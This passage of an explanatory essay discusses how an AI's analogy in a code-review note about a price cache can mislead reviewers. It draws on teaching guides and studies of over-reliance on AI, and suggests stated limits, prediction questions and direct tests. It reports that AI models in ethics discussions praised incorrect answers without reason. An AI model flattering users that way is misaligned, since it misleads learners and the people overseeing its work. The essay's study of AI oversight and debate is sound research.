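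Verified quotations seem to have helped prevent this in the experiment with stories. Khan and colleagues warn that, without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. An analogy could similarly let a debater avoid being checked, because a program can confirm that a line of code exists, but not that a cache is like a desk.

The mistake in the cache is also an omission, so the opponent has no faulty line to quote. But if the code does refresh the prices, the first AI could quote the line that does so. If it failed to, the reviewer would have a good reason to reject the change. This works only if the opponent raises the point, and two copies of one model may both overlook the missing code. The reviewer would then read a debate about something else.

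## Ways to make an analogy checkable

A second AI may overlook the missing refresh code, so it would be safer if the first AI's note led the reviewer to look for it. Science teachers have a similar problem, because students carry over more of an analogy than the teacher intended. Teachers usually respond by spelling out how the familiar thing matches the new one and where it doesn't. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have tried making people think before they can accept an answer. Few controlled trials have tested either remedy, and none appears to have used analogies written by an AI.

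### Two guides for teachers

The table lists the six steps of Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model in the order given by CSUN's *Science Teaching Series*, a university web page for teachers. The example compares the eye to a film camera and draws on Harrison and Treagust (2006), in *Teaching and Learning with Analogies*.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduce the target | The eye forms images of what we look at |
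| 2. Review the base | The class recalls how a camera takes a picture |
| 3. Identify the relevant features | Aperture, film and lens cap; pupil, retina and eyelid |
| 4. Map the similarities | The aperture adjusts to the light, and so does the pupil |
| 5. Indicate the limitations | A camera makes one permanent image, while two eyes make changing ones |
| 6. Draw conclusions | The class works out what the pupil does in bright sunlight |

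The AI's sentence about the desk skips the fifth step. In this order, students hear the analogy's limitations before they draw conclusions, so they can leave out the parts that don't match. But the medical students who knew that blood vessels stretch still missed what followed from it, so a teacher should probably state both the difference and its consequence.

Harrison and Treagust report that teachers regularly forgot one or more of the six steps. Treagust and colleagues therefore proposed a three-stage guide called Focus, Action, Reflection (FAR). Before the lesson, the teacher considers whether the concept is hard enough to need an analogy, what students already believe about it, and which familiar experience might help. During the lesson, the teacher checks that students know the base, then discusses with them how it is like and unlike the target. Afterwards, the teacher decides whether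 the analogy was clear or confusing and what to change.

The guide relies on a teacher who can see how the class responds, but an AI writing a note can't see how its reader responds. Harrison and Treagust describe a teacher, Sally, who compared electric current to a train carrying passengers, who stand for energy, between stations. Partway through, she realised that her version was teaching students that current slows down and stops, as trains do at stations. She dropped the analogy and explained what had gone wrong.

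Support for both guides comes mainly from case studies and expert judgement. Harrison and Treagust (1993), in *Teaching with Analogies*, evaluated Glynn's model in a case study of tenth-grade optics. They report that, in their experience, the FAR guide improves understanding and reduces misconceptions. No controlled trial appears to have compared the same analogy with and without a statement of its limitations, the comparison that matters most for an AI's note.

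Teachers who follow a guide can still produce flawed analogies. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined the teaching plans of 75 graduate teaching assistants who had a structured design tool, which Petchey (2022) identifies as the FAR guide. Most used it systematically, but some of their analogies still demanded too much of students' attention or gave human motives to things that have none. The study did not measure what students learned. An AI might skip fewer steps than a busy teacher, but it would still have to do each step correctly.

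### Keeping both sides in view

Learners also need to compare the two sides of an analogy, which is harder if they have to remember one of them. Begolli and Richland (2013), in *Visual Support for Instructional Analogy*, tested this with a mathematics lesson on ratios. The teacher compared three ways of solving a problem, one of which was the common mistake of subtracting the numbers. The researchers filmed the lesson from three angles, then randomly assigned 78 pupils to watch a version that showed all the solutions on the board, only the latest one, or none.

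| Change in percentage points after the lesson (a week later in brackets) | All solutions visible | Only the latest visible | None visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving ratio problems | +13 (+20) | +2 (−1) | +19 (+27) |
| Understanding of ratios | +23 (+25) | +18 (+13) | +11 (+18) |
| Use of subtraction where it was wrong | −7 (−10) | +9 (+12) | −2 (−3) |
| Score on similar problems where subtraction was right | −28 (−24) | −10 (−7) | −19 (−14) |

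Pupils who saw only the latest solution did worst on most measures and made the common mistake more often than before. Pupils who could see everything were significantly better at solving ratio problems than the first group, both immediately and a week later. But after a week they did not do significantly better than pupils who had only listened. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against showing one side at a time than for showing both.

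Pupils who saw all the solutions used subtraction less where it was wrong, but the last row of the table shows that they also did worse on problems where it was right. They seem to have become warier of subtraction in general. An overseer might similarly reject more good work along with the bad.

Richland and McDonough found a more clearly favourable result in *Learning by analogy* (2010). When teachers put two problems side by side and gestured between them, learners applied the method to more new problems and were less often misled by irrelevant features, even a week later.

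Both studies compared one mathematics problem or solution with another, so applying their findings to everyday analogies is an extrapolation. The findings suggest putting each part of the desk comparison next to the code it describes. A reviewer who has the note and the code in separate windows has to remember the comparison while reading the code.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A person who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer can't simply adopt it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this requirement and two other ways of making people think, which they call cognitive forcing. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

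Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. With cognitive forcing, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers found no significant differences between these three designs and pooled them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
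| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly change the overall share of correct choices. The figures imply that people accepted the AI's right suggestions about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions would then have grown from about 8 points to 19. That is an improvement in judgement, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without the AI.

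Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but found the task no harder. They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, although neither difference was significant. But participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a review tool by asking staff which they preferred could therefore end up with one that lets more errors through. The benefits of the forcing designs were clearer for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

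The researchers pooled the designs, so the result does not show how much answering first helps by itself. In the Delft experiments, answering first did not stop people from accepting wrong advice, probably because their first answers were little or no better than guesses. The cache reviewer would have the same problem if asked to approve or reject the change before reading the note. It would be more useful for them to first predict something they understand, such as the price a customer will see.

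### AI that questions the reader or states an analogy's limits

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this general kind on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, and another what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

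People asked about the AI's assumptions overlooked significantly fewer errors than those asked about a failed step (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. Participants nonetheless found the questions about a failed step more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It links the questions about assumptions to less accurate reviews, reverses the order of all four groups, and makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without. The researchers may have coded accurate reviews as inaccurate in this analysis, though the paper does not confirm it. If they did, the questions about assumptions roughly halved the odds of a wrong judgement compared with no questions.

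The questions in that experiment had no right or wrong answers, so participants never learned whether they had misunderstood something. A question about the cached price does have a right answer, but someone other than the AI should mark it. Bernstein and Sibia cite a study of AI-led discussions about computing ethics in which the models praised incorrect answers without good reason. They also suggest that students could find and repair flaws in an AI's analogies, but nobody has tested whether this improves understanding.

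Some systems assess an analogy without involving a reader. Barakat and Kochmar told their AI judge to give top marks for explanatory power if a learner could use the analogy to predict what the target does. They also told the judge that learners can reason about Ohm's law from water in pipes, but many of Gentner and Gentner's students could not. Asking readers to make predictions would directly test whether an analogy helps them predict, which the judge can only estimate.

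AI explanations can also include caveats about where their analogies fail. In one example, a model compares the brain to a computer and adds that the brain works in parallel and the computer serially. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), which gives the example, argues that the model repeated this caveat from its training data rather than working it out. If the caveat is true, it is equally useful to a reader either way. But well-known caveats about caches apply to caches in general, and a reviewer needs to know where the analogy fails for the particular change under review. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such caveats help people catch mistakes.

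### The cache note, rewritten

These ideas suggest a longer version of the AI's note:

> This change adds a cache, a small, fast store for the prices customers look up most. It is like keeping the files you use most on your desk instead of in the archive. The desk is the cache, and the archive is the database. Both the desk and the cache have limited room, so when either is full, something has to be removed. The comparison fails in one important way. A file leaves the archive when you take it, but the cache holds only a copy of each price, which can go out of date if the price in the database changes. Before you approve the change, can you tell what a customer will see if the cache holds a price of 40 euros and the shop lowered it to 30 in the database a minute ago? Which lines of code decide this?

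Each addition could prevent a different wrong approval:

| Addition | Faulty change that the reviewer might otherwise approve | How the addition helps |
|---|---|---|
| The mapping | The cache never removes anything, so the memory fills up | The reviewer looks for the code that makes room |
| The limit | Nothing refreshes the copies | The reviewer knows that copies need refreshing |
| The prediction | The code refreshes the copies only once an hour | To answer, the reviewer has to find out when the refresh happens |

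The mapping and the limit would fit a note about any cache, so the reviewer learns from them only what to look for. The question is more specific because its answer depends on the code. It also resembles the instructions that helped students judge how well they understood a text by whether they could explain it.

This version takes perhaps half a minute to read instead of a few seconds, and answering the question takes longer. Some reviewers will skip it. Those who can't read code may be unable to answer, but they would at least discover this before approving the change. Gray and Holyoak recommend that learners draw their own inferences from an analogy when they already know something about the subject, so a complete beginner may need help with the question.

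### When the AI is wrong about the cache

All three additions fail if the AI has misunderstood its own change. Suppose the code stores each copy under a product number and a currency, but tries to delete it using the product number alone. It finds nothing under that number, so it deletes nothing. The AI mistakenly writes that the cache drops its copy whenever a price changes. The reviewer predicts that the customer will see 30 euros, finds the lines that are supposed to delete the copy, and approves the change, but the customer still sees the old price of 40 euros.

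Harrison and Treagust argue that an analogy will probably produce more misconceptions unless someone involved understands the target. An AI can't always judge this for itself, as Shao and colleagues found when GPT-4o chose among its own analogies. A more capable AI will make such mistakes less often, but a reviewer who has only its note can't tell when it has made one.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence from the target itself. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, showed how much this can matter. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had picked out, or another AI's explanation:

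| What people could consult | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 59% | 39 points | 25 |

(The acceptance rates follow from the paper's figures for overall acceptance and accuracy. The times are for correct judgements.)

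The explanations saved time, but people who used them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. The passages saved some of that time without reducing the gap between the right and wrong answers people accepted. People accepted fewer of both with the passages, perhaps because a passage sometimes left out what they needed.

For software, the reviewer can also see what the program does. Brophy and Schwartz, in *Interactive Analogies*, argue that the greatest weakness of an analogy in teaching may be that it gives learners no feedback. They paired a simulated electric circuit with a simulated water system and asked engineering students to predict what would happen. One student expected a 10-watt bulb to let through less current than a 5-watt bulb, and was very surprised to see it let through more. This pilot study had no comparison group, but it shows how a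 simulation can reveal a mistake that the analogy and the learner's own reasoning had not.

The equivalent test for the cache has four steps:

1. Set the price to 40 euros in the database.
2. Look it up in the shop, so that the cache stores a copy.
3. Lower the price to 30 in the database.
4. Look it up again a minute later.

If the shop still shows 40, the reviewer should reject the change, regardless of the note. The second step is easy to forget, but without it there would be no old copy to find, so the test would pass even if nothing refreshed the cache. If the AI wrote the test, the reviewer can ask an engineer to remove the refresh code and run the test again. If it still passes, it isn't checking whether the cache was refreshed.

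Many reviewers say they already work this way. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, 125 respondents (62.5%) said they check more deeply, for example by running the code themselves or inspecting its tests, because such code can look clean and still be wrong. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how many errors these checks caught.

A test also covers only the situation someone thought to include. The four steps above would reveal an outdated price, but not a cache that never removes anything and fills memory after a month.
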